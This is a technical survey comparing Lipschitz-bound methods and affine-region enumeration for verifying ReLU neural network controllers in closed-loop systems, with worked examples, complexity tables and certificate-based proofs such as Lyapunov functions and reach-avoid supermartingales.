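# Lipschitz bounds and affine-region enumeration for verifying neural network controllers: how each scales with input dimension

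## What has to be proved about a neural network controller

A neural network controller is a trained network that turns measurements of a machine, which control engineers call the plant, into commands for it. For example, it might turn a distance and a speed into a brake setting, or a camera image into a steering angle. Training produces the rule that the controller follows, so nobody writes it down, and simulation shows only how the controller behaves in the situations simulated. Formal verification aims for a proof that covers every state in a stated range.

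Such a proof can use two properties of a network built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). First, the change in the network's output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the smallest such multiple is the network's Lipschitz constant. Second, the input space divides into finitely many pieces, called affine regions, and on each one the network computes an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Both properties hold for any number of inputs, but the computation needed to use them grows with that number, at a different rate for each property.

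### The loop, and three questions about it

In discrete time the plant and its controller together obey

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, u(x(t))\big),$$

where $x(t)$ is the state (a short list of numbers such as position and speed), $u$ is the controller and $f$ is the plant's response. Each new state goes back into the controller, hence the name closed loop. Checking the network alone is an easier job and does not answer the question. Tools that do so cannot establish that the whole system stays safe over time, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, points out.

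Engineers usually ask whether the state stays out of an unsafe set, whether it reaches a target, and whether it settles at an equilibrium. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses an emergency braking benchmark that combines the first two questions. The state is the car's speed and its distance to a stationary obstacle, and the controller sets the brake 20 times a second. The distance must never fall to zero, and the speed must reach zero within 238 steps, a little under 12 seconds. Starting states range from 0 to 60 metres and from 0 to 30 metres per second. From many of them, no controller can prevent a collision, because full braking in this model slows the car by 7.93 m/s², and a car at top speed needs about 57 metres to stop. A useful verifier therefore has to sort the starting states into safe and unsafe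 ones rather than give a single yes or no for the whole range.

Settling concerns the loop's long-run behavior. In *Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)*, Vincent and Schwager (2022) studied a model of an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a runway. They found three equilibria, or states at which the loop stays still, of which two were stable and one was unstable. It therefore makes sense to ask which starting states lead to each equilibrium. Those states form the equilibrium's region of attraction.

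One can attack the avoid and reach questions by computing, step after step, a set that certainly contains every state the loop could be in. The excess in each set carries over into the next, and for that reason *Vancomycert* describes this kind of analysis as limited to finite time horizons. A certificate gets around the limit. It is a function of the state whose properties, once checked, prove stability or safety for all time. The best known is the Lyapunov function $V$, a sort of energy. In the version that Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, use for discrete time, $V$ is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and satisfies

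$$V(x(t+1)) \le (1-\kappa)\,V(x(t))$$

for some fixed $\kappa$ between 0 and 1. If this holds throughout a set that the loop cannot leave, every trajectory that starts in the set converges to the equilibrium. A barrier function does the same service for safety: it is non-negative on the safe set, and a condition on its rate of change keeps the state from crossing the line where it is zero.

A certificate is useful for verification because it reduces a question about infinitely many steps to an inequality about one step, to be checked at every state in a box. But the certificate has to be found first, and a failed search proves nothing about whether the system is stable. Vincent and Schwager cite very small piecewise affine systems that are known to be stable but for which a variety of Lyapunov methods fail to find a certificate.

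### ReLU networks and their pieces

Each hidden unit of a ReLU network forms a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs plus a constant and outputs $\max(0, z)$. The units sit in $H$ hidden layers of $w$ units each, and the final layer takes a weighted sum without the maximum. The smallest interesting example has one input and two hidden units:

$$u(x) = |x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The activation pattern at an input is the list of which hidden units are active there. Vincent and Schwager write 1 for a unit whose weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, the pattern is (1, 0) for positive $x$ and (0, 1) for negative $x$. The pattern (1, 1) is impossible because $x$ would have to be both positive and negative, and (0, 0) occurs only at $x = 0$. So only two of the four combinations of 0 and 1 occur over an interval.

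Fixing the pattern removes the nonlinearity, because every unit now either passes its weighted sum on or outputs zero. With one hidden layer the network becomes

$$u(x) = W_2 D\,(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2,$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with the pattern's ones and zeros on it. Deeper networks work the same way with one such matrix per layer. The conditions for a pattern ("this sum is positive, that one is not") are linear inequalities in $x$, so the inputs that share it fill a polyhedron, and this polyhedron is the affine region. In the example the regions are the two half-lines, with slopes 1 and −1. Vincent and Schwager's taxiing loop, with camera, controller and aircraft folded into one ReLU network of two state variables, has 93,298 regions.

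*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the literature defines "region" in several ways that do not agree, which has caused confusion and some minor flaws. For example, the function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$ everywhere, so it is one affine function, yet it has two activation patterns. Counting by pattern suits verification better, since patterns are what a program can enumerate. It gives two regions here, because sets with no interior, such as the point $x = 0$, do not count.

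### The Lipschitz constant, and bounds on it

The Lipschitz constant of $u$ is the smallest $L$ for which

$$\|u(x) - u(y)\| \le L\,\|x - y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs. The double bars stand for a norm, a way of measuring the length of a vector, and the 2-norm is ordinary Euclidean length. For $|x|$ the constant is 1, the steeper of its two slopes in absolute value (they tie).

Finding $L$ exactly is hard for all but very small networks, so people compute a Lipschitz bound, a number guaranteed to be at least $L$. The simplest is the norm product, which finds the largest factor by which each weight matrix can stretch a vector and multiplies these factors together. A ReLU never stretches a vector, so it adds no factor. In the example, $W_1 = (1, -1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1, 1)$ each have 2-norm $\sqrt{2}$, so the bound is 2, twice the true constant.

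The factor of two arises because multiplying norms combines the worst case of each layer, even if no input produces both at once. Away from zero, when $x$ moves by a small $\delta$, the two weighted sums move by $\delta$ and $-\delta$, a vector of length $\sqrt{2}\,\delta$. Only one unit is active, though, so the hidden layer's output moves by just $\delta$. The last layer would stretch that movement by $\sqrt{2}$ if both units rose together, but they never do. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) uses the same function to argue against layer-by-layer bounds of this kind, because training a network to represent $|x|$ while penalising the bound creates two conflicting objectives. Better bounds exist, but they take more computation.

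The largest slope measured across a sample of a network's inputs may be lower than $L$, so a proof cannot use it as an upper bound. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, make this objection to an earlier method that scales well but does not guarantee an upper bound.

Lipschitz constants can also be global or local. A global constant covers all pairs of inputs, while a local constant covers only pairs within a given set and so can be much smaller. For example, the braking controller above clamps its output between 0 and 1, so its local constant is zero on any set of inputs where it commands full braking, however steep the network is elsewhere. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) uses local constants because they give tighter bounds.

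With a single input the choice of norm makes no difference to $L$. With several it can matter more than anything else about the bound. Take $u(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_d$, a plain sum of $d$ inputs:

| How the change in input is measured | Lipschitz constant of the sum | With $d = 2$ | With $d = 3{,}073$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm (sum of the absolute changes) | $1$ | 1 | 1 |
| 2-norm (Euclidean length) | $\sqrt{d}$ | 1.4 | about 55 |
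| ∞-norm (largest single change) | $d$ | 2 | 3,073 |

The same function can have different Lipschitz constants in different norms. Verifiers mostly work on boxes, and a cube-shaped box is a ball in the ∞-norm, whereas many Lipschitz bounds are stated in the 2-norm. Fazlyab and colleagues show how to convert between norms. Changing the input norm from the 2-norm to the ∞-norm can increase the bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the input dimension. This is tolerable for two states, but for a few thousand pixels it can make the bound too loose to be useful. Comparing two published Lipschitz bounds therefore means little without checking that they use the same norm.

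### Two meanings of input dimension

In the colour version of the braking benchmark, the controller takes 3,073 inputs, made up of a camera frame of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, plus the speed. The greyscale version has 1,025 inputs, and the camera in the taxiing benchmark supplies 128. The plant has two states in all three. "Input dimension" could therefore mean the number of controller inputs or the number of plant states, which differ by a factor of over a thousand in the colour braking benchmark.

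The amount of computation needed for verification depends on the number of real variables over which the property must hold. From here on, input dimension, $d$, means that number. If the property is that no small change to any pixel alters the steering, $d$ is the number of pixels. If the property is that the car stops in time from every starting distance and speed, $d$ is 2, provided that there is a way to produce the image for each combination of distance and speed. When a controller reads the state directly, its inputs are the state variables, so $d$ is the same for both kinds of property. According to *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), existing closed-loop tools assume that the controller takes a short state vector as its input.

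For cameras the usual way out is a surrogate, a generative model that renders an image from the state and a few extra variables for things like lighting. Surrogate, controller and plant then form one function of a handful of variables. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) describes this as projecting the problem from image space down to state space, and notes a further difficulty with staying among the images: it is not obvious how to define safety there. (Which arrays of pixels count as a crash?)

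Working with a few variables instead of every sensor reading greatly reduces the number of cells to check. Akinwande and colleagues divide the range of each of the two states into 100 slices, which gives 10,000 cells, and allow for every sun altitude from 0° to 90° within each cell. Slicing all 3,073 sensor readings the same way would give $10^{6146}$ cells. The verification still takes a lot of computation, because every bound has to pass through the rendered pixels and the network that processes them. On the colour benchmark, their procedure used 550 GPU-hours and resolved a little over 80% of the cells, with nearly all the others not yet analysed. The proof also covers only the surrogate, and no formal guarantee connects the surrogate to the camera it replaces, so part of the difficulty has moved from verification to modelling.

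### Sound and complete methods

A verifier can answer true, false or unknown. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call it sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Either is trivial to achieve alone, because a program that always answers "unknown" is sound and one that always answers "true" is complete. Of the two, soundness is essential for safety. In practice, a complete method would settle every case given enough time, but Li and colleagues say that their own complete search has a time budget and returns an inconclusive result when the budget runs out. Even a sound verifier's proof normally applies to the network in exact arithmetic, and Szász and colleagues show that the deployed network, which uses rounded arithmetic, can behave differently.

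Closed-loop verification also has theoretical limits. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) study whether a ReLU network on four variables, four units wide, that feeds its output back into itself can ever carry a state from one box into another. If the time limit is written in unary, with one stroke per step, the problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every instance is very unlikely. If the limit is written in binary, where a short number can represent a vast number of steps, the problem is NEXP-complete, which is harder still. With no time limit it is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers correctly in every case. The hard instances are networks built to simulate a computer, which nobody would train as a controller, so the result does not rule out verifying ordinary loops. But it shows that a small input dimension does not guarantee easy verification,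 and that no method can be both sound and complete for all loops over unlimited time.

### Three ways to go about it

One approach is to compute a single Lipschitz bound on the network's slope and use it to extend what is known at some states to all the states near them. Another is to check the property on every affine region in the range. Each check is comparatively easy because the network is affine there. A third is to search the regions without listing them all, using quickly computed bounds to settle large sets of inputs and splitting only the sets that remain unsettled.

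A toy loop makes the difference concrete. Let the plant be $x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) - 0.25\,u(x(t))$ with the controller $u(x) = |x|$, and take $V(x) = |x|$ as the Lyapunov function. Since $u(0) = 0$, any Lipschitz bound $\hat L$ on the controller gives

$$|x(t+1)| \le (0.5 + 0.25\,\hat L)\,|x(t)|.$$

With the true constant 1, the factor is 0.75, which proves that the loop settles at zero. With the norm product 2, the factor is exactly 1, so the result is "unknown" even though the loop is stable. Listing the pieces gives $x(t+1) = 0.25\,x(t)$ on the positive side and $0.75\,x(t)$ on the negative side, which proves stability. A search would start with a rough bound over the whole range and, if that did not prove stability, split on whether the first unit is active. In this network, that split also determines whether the other unit is active, leaving two exact cases.

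## How an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is computed

A Lipschitz bound can be computed from the weight matrices alone, without listing the affine regions. The fastest method takes a few matrix operations, and increasing the input dimension from 2 to 3,073 only makes the first matrix wider. The other methods in this section use more computation to get a bound closer to the true constant.

### The norm product

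Take two inputs $x$ and $y$ and follow the difference between them through the network. The first layer's constants cancel, which leaves $W_1(x-y)$, a vector at most $\|W_1\|$ times as long as $x-y$. The ReLUs never lengthen it. The next matrix stretches the result by at most $\|W_2\|$, and so on up to the output, so

$$L \le \|W_{H+1}\|\cdots\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

In the 2-norm, $\|W\|$ is the largest singular value of $W$. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) notes that power iteration computes this value efficiently. Power iteration repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. The result approaches the norm from below, so a proof should add a small margin. One pass through the network takes on the order of $dw + (H-1)w^2$ multiplications, which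 is linear in the input dimension $d$ and does not depend on the number of affine regions.

The product equals the true constant only if some change in the input is stretched by the maximum factor at every layer and no ReLU cuts any of it off. In the $|x|$ example above, the product is too large because the two units are never active together. Misaligned directions can make the bound much looser. Suppose the first matrix multiplies one coordinate by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second matrix does the reverse. The network then outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ in each coordinate, so its constant is 1. But each matrix has norm 10, which makes the norm product 100. Stacking five such pairs raises the product to $10^{10}$ while the constant stays at 1. Trained networks are rarely this extreme, but the overestimates still multiply with depth, and Pauli and colleagues identify deep networks as the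 case where the bound gets loose.

### LipSDP

In 2019 Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, which handles all the layers in one optimisation problem instead of taking the worst case of each. Compare two inputs again, and let $\Delta v_i$ be the change in hidden unit $i$'s weighted sum and $\Delta z_i$ the change in its output. Between any two points, the slope of a ReLU lies between 0 and 1. One can write this "slope restriction" as a quadratic inequality,

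$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i) \ge 0.$$

Now take a network with one hidden layer, choose a multiplier $\lambda_i \ge 0$ for each unit and a number $\rho$, and form

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|\Delta u\|^2 - 2\sum_i \lambda_i\,\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i - \Delta z_i).$$

Suppose this expression is non-negative for all $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. For an actual ReLU network the sum is also non-negative, so $\|\Delta u\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a Lipschitz bound. Since $\Delta v = W_1\Delta x$ and $\Delta u = W_2\Delta z$, the expression is a quadratic form in $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. It is non-negative everywhere exactly when its matrix is positive semidefinite, and the entries of that matrix depend linearly on $\rho$ and the $\lambda_i$. Minimising $\rho$ under this condition is therefore a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its global minimum. For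 deeper networks, the sum has one term for each unit in every layer.

For $|x|$, the bound can be computed by hand. The two weighted sums change by $\delta$ and $-\delta$. With both multipliers and $\rho$ set to 1, the expression reduces to $(\delta - \Delta z_1 + \Delta z_2)^2$, which is never negative. The bound is therefore 1, which is the true constant, whereas the norm product gave 2. LipSDP also returns 1 for the network that stretches and squeezes its coordinates if each unit has its own multiplier, but about 50 if all units share one.

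LipSDP can still be loose, because the slope restriction doesn't limit which units can be active together. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP returns 2, the same as the norm product, because it allows both units to have slope 1 at once. It also doesn't use the biases, so two networks that differ only in their biases get the same bound even if one has a much larger constant.

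The same function casts doubt on part of the evidence for LipSDP's accuracy. Fazlyab and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and report that their bounds almost coincide with the true constants. They compared the bounds with the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they describe as a lower bound on $L$. For a ReLU network this holds if some input activates every unit at once, but not in general. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, the norm is 2 and $L$ is 1. Since LipSDP's relaxation can never go below this norm, the comparison does show that LipSDP had little room left to improve, but it doesn't establish how close the bounds came to $L$.

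Fazlyab and colleagues present three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Layer uses one multiplier per layer, LipSDP-Neuron uses one per unit, and LipSDP-Network adds one for every pair of units. LipSDP-Network is unsound, although they present it as the most accurate. Its extra inequalities require the difference between two units' outputs to satisfy the slope restriction as well. Suppose both weighted sums rise by 1 while one unit is active and the other is not. The difference between the sums stays the same, but the difference between the outputs changes by 1, which violates the inequality. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, cite an earlier counterexample and compare their method only with LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. From here on, LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron.

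The time needed to solve the semidefinite program depends mostly on the number of hidden units. Each input and each hidden unit adds a row to the program's matrix, but inputs add no multipliers. On a desktop-class processor, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for a single hidden layer of 500 units and 12 minutes for one of 3,000, about 140 times as long for six times the units. For deep networks, they split the layers into blocks of five, bounded each block and multiplied the results. This took about 12 minutes for a network with 500 layers of 100 units. But each split loosens the bound, as multiplying layer norms does, because the worst-case inputs for neighbouring blocks need not match.

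### Solving the program one layer at a time

Xu and Sivaranjani avoid the large program by using its structure. Each layer interacts only with its neighbours, so the big matrix has non-zero blocks only on and next to its diagonal. Such a matrix is positive definite exactly when every matrix in a chain of layer-sized ones is. The chain starts from the identity, $M_0 = I$, and continues with

$$M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i,$$

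where $\Lambda_i$ is a diagonal matrix holding layer $i$'s multipliers. (The last link has an extra term for the output.) So far nothing is lost. The loss comes from choosing the multipliers in sequence: LipSDP optimises all of them together, whereas ECLipsE fixes one layer's multipliers with a small semidefinite program that takes only the next layer's weights into account, and then moves on. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, gives all units in a layer the same multiplier and computes it from a formula, with no semidefinite program at all. On $|x|$, ECLipsE gives 1 and ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$.

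The tests were run on a laptop, using random networks with four inputs and one output. The table gives some of the bounds, with run times in brackets.

| Layers × units per layer | Norm product | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.626 | 0.526 (15 s) | 0.527 (8 s) | 0.577 (0.02 s) |
| 20 × 100 | 0.346 | 0.276 (789 s) | 0.276 (36 s) | 0.310 (0.07 s) |
| 50 × 40 | 260.8 | 137.0 (499 s) | 137.4 (28 s) | 191.7 (0.04 s) |
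| 100 × 100 | 95.3 | none in 15 min | 57.7 (189 s) | 74.6 (0.19 s) |

Wherever LipSDP finished, the bound from ECLipsE was at most about 1% higher than LipSDP's. On networks of two to five layers, the usual range for controllers that take a short state vector as input, ECLipsE's bound was 15 to 22% lower than the norm product. At 50 layers, the reduction ranged from 28% with 100 units per layer to 62% with 20. Results on random weights may well understate the gain for trained networks, where the layers have adapted to one another.

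Xu and Sivaranjani give the computational complexity of LipSDP as order $H^4w^4$, that of ECLipsE as $Hw^4$ and that of ECLipsE-Fast as $Hw^3$. Splitting by layer therefore helps much more with depth than with width. At 50 layers of 300 units, ECLipsE exceeded a 30-minute limit, while ECLipsE-Fast handled 50 layers of 1,000 units in 16 seconds. They also ran LipDiff, an earlier attempt to speed up the semidefinite program with a different kind of optimisation, on two large GPUs. With 80 units per layer, its bounds were between 1.7 and 156 times the norm product, which makes them useless.

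Pauli and colleagues derive a similar recursion by treating the layers as successive time steps of a dynamical system. Their version also covers convolutional, pooling and residual layers, which matters for controllers that take camera images.

### Weighted norms and averaged activations

A verifier that retrains its networks as it goes needs a new Lipschitz bound each time, and waiting minutes for each one is impractical. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, therefore improve the norm product directly, using two devices that need no optimisation solver. They work in the 1-norm, in which the norm of a matrix is its largest column sum of absolute values. Their worked example is

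$$u(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x_1 - x_2) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1).$$

The columns of $W_1$ sum to 5 and 2, and those of $W_2$ are 1 and 2, so the product of their norms is $5 \times 2 = 10$.

One way to tighten the bound is to use a weighted 1-norm for each hidden layer. The first unit's output counts half as much as the second's in the final sum, so a change in it should get half the weight. With weights of ½ and 1, the largest column sum of $W_1$ falls from 5 to $\tfrac12\cdot 4 + 1 = 3$, and the bound becomes 6. The algorithm works backwards from the output, weighting each unit in proportion to its effect on the next layer. Badings and colleagues prove that no other choice of weights makes the norm product smaller. On the network that stretches and squeezes its coordinates, the weights reduce the bound from 100 to 1 by undoing the needless rescaling.

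The other device goes back to Combettes and Pesquet (2019) and uses the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \tfrac12 z + \tfrac12|z|$. The half without the absolute value is linear, so the matrices on either side of it can be multiplied together before one takes the norm, which lets positive and negative weights cancel. With one hidden layer this gives

$$L \le \tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\| + \tfrac12\,\|W_2\|\,\|W_1\|.$$

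In the example, $W_2W_1 = (2, 1)$, which has norm 2. Averaging this norm with the plain norm product of 10 gives 6. Averaging it with the weighted value of 6 gives 4, which happens to be the true constant, since $u$ has slope 4 in $x_1$ wherever only the first unit is active. The formula also gives the exact constant for $|x|$, because $W_2W_1 = 0$ in that case.

The drawback is that every hidden layer doubles the number of terms, so $H$ layers need $2^H$ terms. The three-layer networks of Badings and colleagues needed 8, and their bounds took 0.2 seconds to compute, or 0.0002 seconds once the code was compiled. When Xu and Sivaranjani ran the method of Combettes and Pesquet on networks with 20 units per layer, 10 layers took 0.1 seconds, 20 layers took 159 seconds, and 30 layers did not finish within 15 minutes.

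It is unclear how tight the averaged formula is compared with LipSDP. Fazlyab and colleagues found LipSDP tighter in their tests, but Xu and Sivaranjani report the reverse by a wide margin, with 0.469 for the averaged formula and 0.856 for LipSDP on a two-layer network whose norm product is 1.020. The 0.469 looks wrong unless "two-layer" means two hidden layers, which is not how Xu and Sivaranjani define it. With one hidden layer, the averaged formula cannot return less than half the norm product, which is 0.510 here.

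Badings and colleagues measured how much the tighter bound helps a verifier that divides the state space into cells, where a smaller bound permits larger cells. The verifier must prove that a system reaches its goal safely with at least a given probability. They ran it with and without the two techniques, on networks with three hidden layers of 128 units.

- On an inverted pendulum with a required probability of 99.9999%, the tighter bound cut the average time from 218 to 137 seconds.
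- On a harder version of a linear system, at 99%, it cut the time from 668 to 110 seconds. At 99.9% and above, the verifier succeeded reliably only with the tighter bound.
- On the easy version of the same system it made almost no difference.
- On a robot with three state variables, the plain norm product failed at every probability they tried, and the tighter bound worked up to 99.99%.

They also compared their bound with LipBaB, a branch-and-bound method that can compute the Lipschitz constant exactly if it runs long enough. LipBaB's first bound came after half a second and was on average 40% larger than theirs. It usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a smaller bound than theirs.

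### Exact constants on a box

All the bounds so far are global, but verification often requires the constant only on a given box. There, the constant equals the steepest slope among the affine regions that overlap the box. Computing that slope exactly is NP-hard.

LipMIP, which Jordan and Dimakis introduced in 2020, expresses the search for the steepest slope as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1. Each hidden unit that may switch within the box gets one such variable. The slope is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive units zeroed out, and a solver finds the largest slope that any input in the box can produce. In the worst case, the work doubles with each unit that may switch, so it depends on the size of the box as well as the size of the network.

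Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022), in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks*, object that LipMIP is exact in theory but runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Their own method, lipDT, uses interval arithmetic that rounds outwards, so rounding errors cannot push the answer below the true constant. It works as follows:

1. For each box, compute an interval that contains every slope the network has there. A unit that may switch within the box contributes the whole interval from 0 to 1.
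2. Discard any box whose largest possible slope is below a slope that some other box certainly reaches.
3. Halve every remaining box along every coordinate and repeat, until the upper and lower values for the constant are close enough or the boxes become too numerous.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the two values converge for almost every ReLU network. The exceptions are networks whose units switch in the same places, such as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For any box that touches zero, however small, the computed slope ranges from 0 to 2, so the upper value never drops to the true slope of 1.

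Rounding can make LipMIP's result far too low, as shown by a contrived test on a network with 2 inputs and 2 hidden units. The test used a box of radius $10^{-7}$ around the point where both units switch. lipDT found a constant of 0.323 after five rounds of halving, while LipMIP returned 0.041, which is 87% too low. The two methods agreed once the box was large enough. On a digit classifier with 784 inputs and a box of radius 0.001, LipMIP's error was less than a ten-millionth of the constant. An error that small is negligible in practice, but a value even slightly too low is not an upper bound.

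The main weakness of lipDT is that it scales poorly with input dimension. Halving a box along all $d$ coordinates produces $2^d$ boxes, which is 4 for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. The digit classifier would need $2^{784}$, and lipDT could handle it only because Zhou and colleagues chose a box that needed no halving. They consider about 10 inputs the limit under favourable conditions.

The computation lipDT needs reportedly grows nearly linearly with the size of the network. The depth test used random networks with 4 inputs and 1 to 10 hidden layers of 10 units, on a box of radius 0.001. A box that small probably contains few affine regions. The width test used networks with 2 inputs and a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 units. It fixed the number of halvings, so it measures the computation needed to process the boxes, not how many boxes a wider network needs. These tests therefore don't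 establish that lipDT scales linearly on a controller with many affine regions over its full operating range.

However, a network with more pieces does not always have a larger constant. Zhou and colleagues also trained single-input networks with 3 to 3,000 hidden units on the same eleven data points. The constant peaked at 21 units and stayed near 4 from about 125 units.

Some popular tools only estimate the Lipschitz constant. CLEVER, the sampling method from *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, gave an estimate 13% too low on the two-unit network. SeqLip, which greedily approximates the worst activation pattern, gave estimates 34% too low on that network and 93% too high on the digit classifier.

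In the table below, the costs in neurons for LipSDP and both versions of ECLipsE are those given by Xu and Sivaranjani.

| Method | Cost in input dimension $d$ | Cost in neurons ($H$ layers of $w$) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm product | Linear | $Hw^2$ | Upper bound, global |
| Weighted 1-norms | Linear | $Hw^2$ | Upper bound, global |
| Weighted 1-norms with averaged activations | Linear | $2^H$ terms | Upper bound, global |
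| LipSDP | Polynomial ($d$ extra matrix rows) | $H^4w^4$ | Upper bound, global |
| ECLipsE | Linear, in the first layer only | $Hw^4$ | Upper bound, global |
| ECLipsE-Fast | Linear, in the first layer only | $Hw^3$ | Upper bound, global |
| LipMIP | No fixed rate; depends on how many units may switch in the box | Exponential in the worst case | Exact on a box, apart from rounding |
| lipDT | $2^d$ new boxes per halving | Nearly linear for a fixed number of halvings | Upper and lower bound on a box, rounding included |
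| CLEVER | One slope computation per sample | One slope computation per sample | Estimate only |

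## How a Lipschitz bound becomes a proof about the closed loop

To prove that a car stops in time or that a pendulum stays upright, a verifier has to combine the controller's Lipschitz bound with a model of the plant. It can use a single bound for the whole range of states, which takes little computation at any input dimension but proves only coarse properties. Alternatively, it can divide the range into cells, check the centre of each cell and use the bound to cover the rest of it. This can prove much finer properties, but the number of cells grows quickly with the input dimension.

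### One bound for the whole range

The simplest application concerns the network alone. Suppose the braking controller responds to one camera image with 0.8 of full braking, anything above 0.5 is acceptable, and the Lipschitz bound in the 2-norm is 2. Then every image closer than 0.3/2 = 0.15 to this one also gets an acceptable command. Fazlyab and colleagues list guarantees of this kind among the applications of a tight bound. The calculation takes a single division for any number of inputs, but the guarantee may be very weak. If all 3,073 inputs can each change by up to $\epsilon$, the image can change by up to about $55\epsilon$ in the 2-norm, so $\epsilon$ must stay below 0.0027. For pixel values between 0 and 1, that is less than one brightness step of an 8-bit image. The guarantee also covers only the command for images near this one, not the motion of the car.

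A gain condition does cover the motion. The Lipschitz constant of a controller bounds its gain, the factor by which it can amplify a signal. For a linear plant $x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(x(t))$ and any two trajectories $x$ and $y$,

$$\|x(t+1)-y(t+1)\| \le \big(\|A\| + \|B\|\,\hat L\big)\,\|x(t)-y(t)\|.$$

If the factor in brackets is below 1, the loop is a contraction, so any two trajectories get closer at every step and all of them settle at the same equilibrium. *Learning Constrained Adaptive Differentiable Predictive Control Policies With Guarantees* (2020) proves stability this way, but uses the closed loop's own slope in each affine region instead of that factor. That condition is easier to meet, though checking it requires knowing the regions.

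Adding the two norms ignores the direction of the control input. For example, the plant $x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u$ is unstable without control. The controller $u = -0.5x$ stabilises it, giving the loop $x(t+1) = 0.7x(t)$, but the factor is 1.2 + 0.5 = 1.7. A tighter Lipschitz bound would not help, because the factor is at least 1.2 for any controller. In this form, the condition can show only that a controller keeps an already stable plant stable.

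One can recover some of the lost information by splitting the controller into a linear part and a remainder, $u(x) = -0.5x + e(x)$, and treating the linear part as part of the plant. The proof then requires the remainder's Lipschitz constant to be below 0.3. This suits networks trained to imitate a known controller, where the remainder is the imitation error. But a small error can still have steep slopes. In tests reported in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022), the error's Lipschitz constant was generally orders of magnitude above the permitted value, which ruled out a proof even where the error itself was small enough.

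More refined gain conditions have the same weakness. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) states one as a matrix inequality but cautions that it may be overly conservative because it does not fully exploit the coupling between the network and the rest of the loop. A local Lipschitz constant can help, but it is valid only while the controller's inputs stay in the region it was computed for. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) uses the gain condition itself to prove that no permitted disturbance can push the inputs out of that region. Even so, the same constant applies throughout the region, so a controller that is steep in one small part of it gets a poor bound everywhere, even if the steepness there is harmless.

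### Reach-avoid supermartingales

Cell-by-cell checking needs a property that one can test at a single state, and a certificate supplies it. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for loops with random disturbances, where

$$x(t+1) = f\big(x(t),\, u(x(t)),\, \omega(t)\big)$$

and $\omega(t)$ is fresh noise at every step. The goal is to prove that, from every starting state, the loop reaches a target set without first entering an unsafe set, with probability at least $\rho$. (This $\rho$ has nothing to do with the one in LipSDP.) The certificate is a function $V$ that is never negative and meets three conditions, given here as Badings and colleagues state them:

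1. $V(x) \le 1$ at every starting state.
2. $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-\rho}$ at every unsafe state.
3. At every state outside the target where $V(x) < \frac{1}{1-\rho}$, the expected value of $V$ one step later is at most $V(x) - \epsilon$, for some fixed $\epsilon > 0$.

Such a function is called a reach-avoid supermartingale. In probability theory, a supermartingale is a random quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. A gambler's money is one example if every game is fair or worse. If the gambler starts with £1 and cannot go into debt, the chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1 in 100. Similarly, with $\rho = 0.99$ the loop can enter the unsafe set only if $V$ climbs from at most 1 to at least 100, which has a probability of at most 1%. The loop also cannot wander forever between the two sets, because $V$ would lose $\epsilon$ per step on average, but $V$ cannot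 be negative. The expected time until the loop reaches the target or $V$ reaches $\frac{1}{1-\rho}$ is at most $1/\epsilon$ steps.

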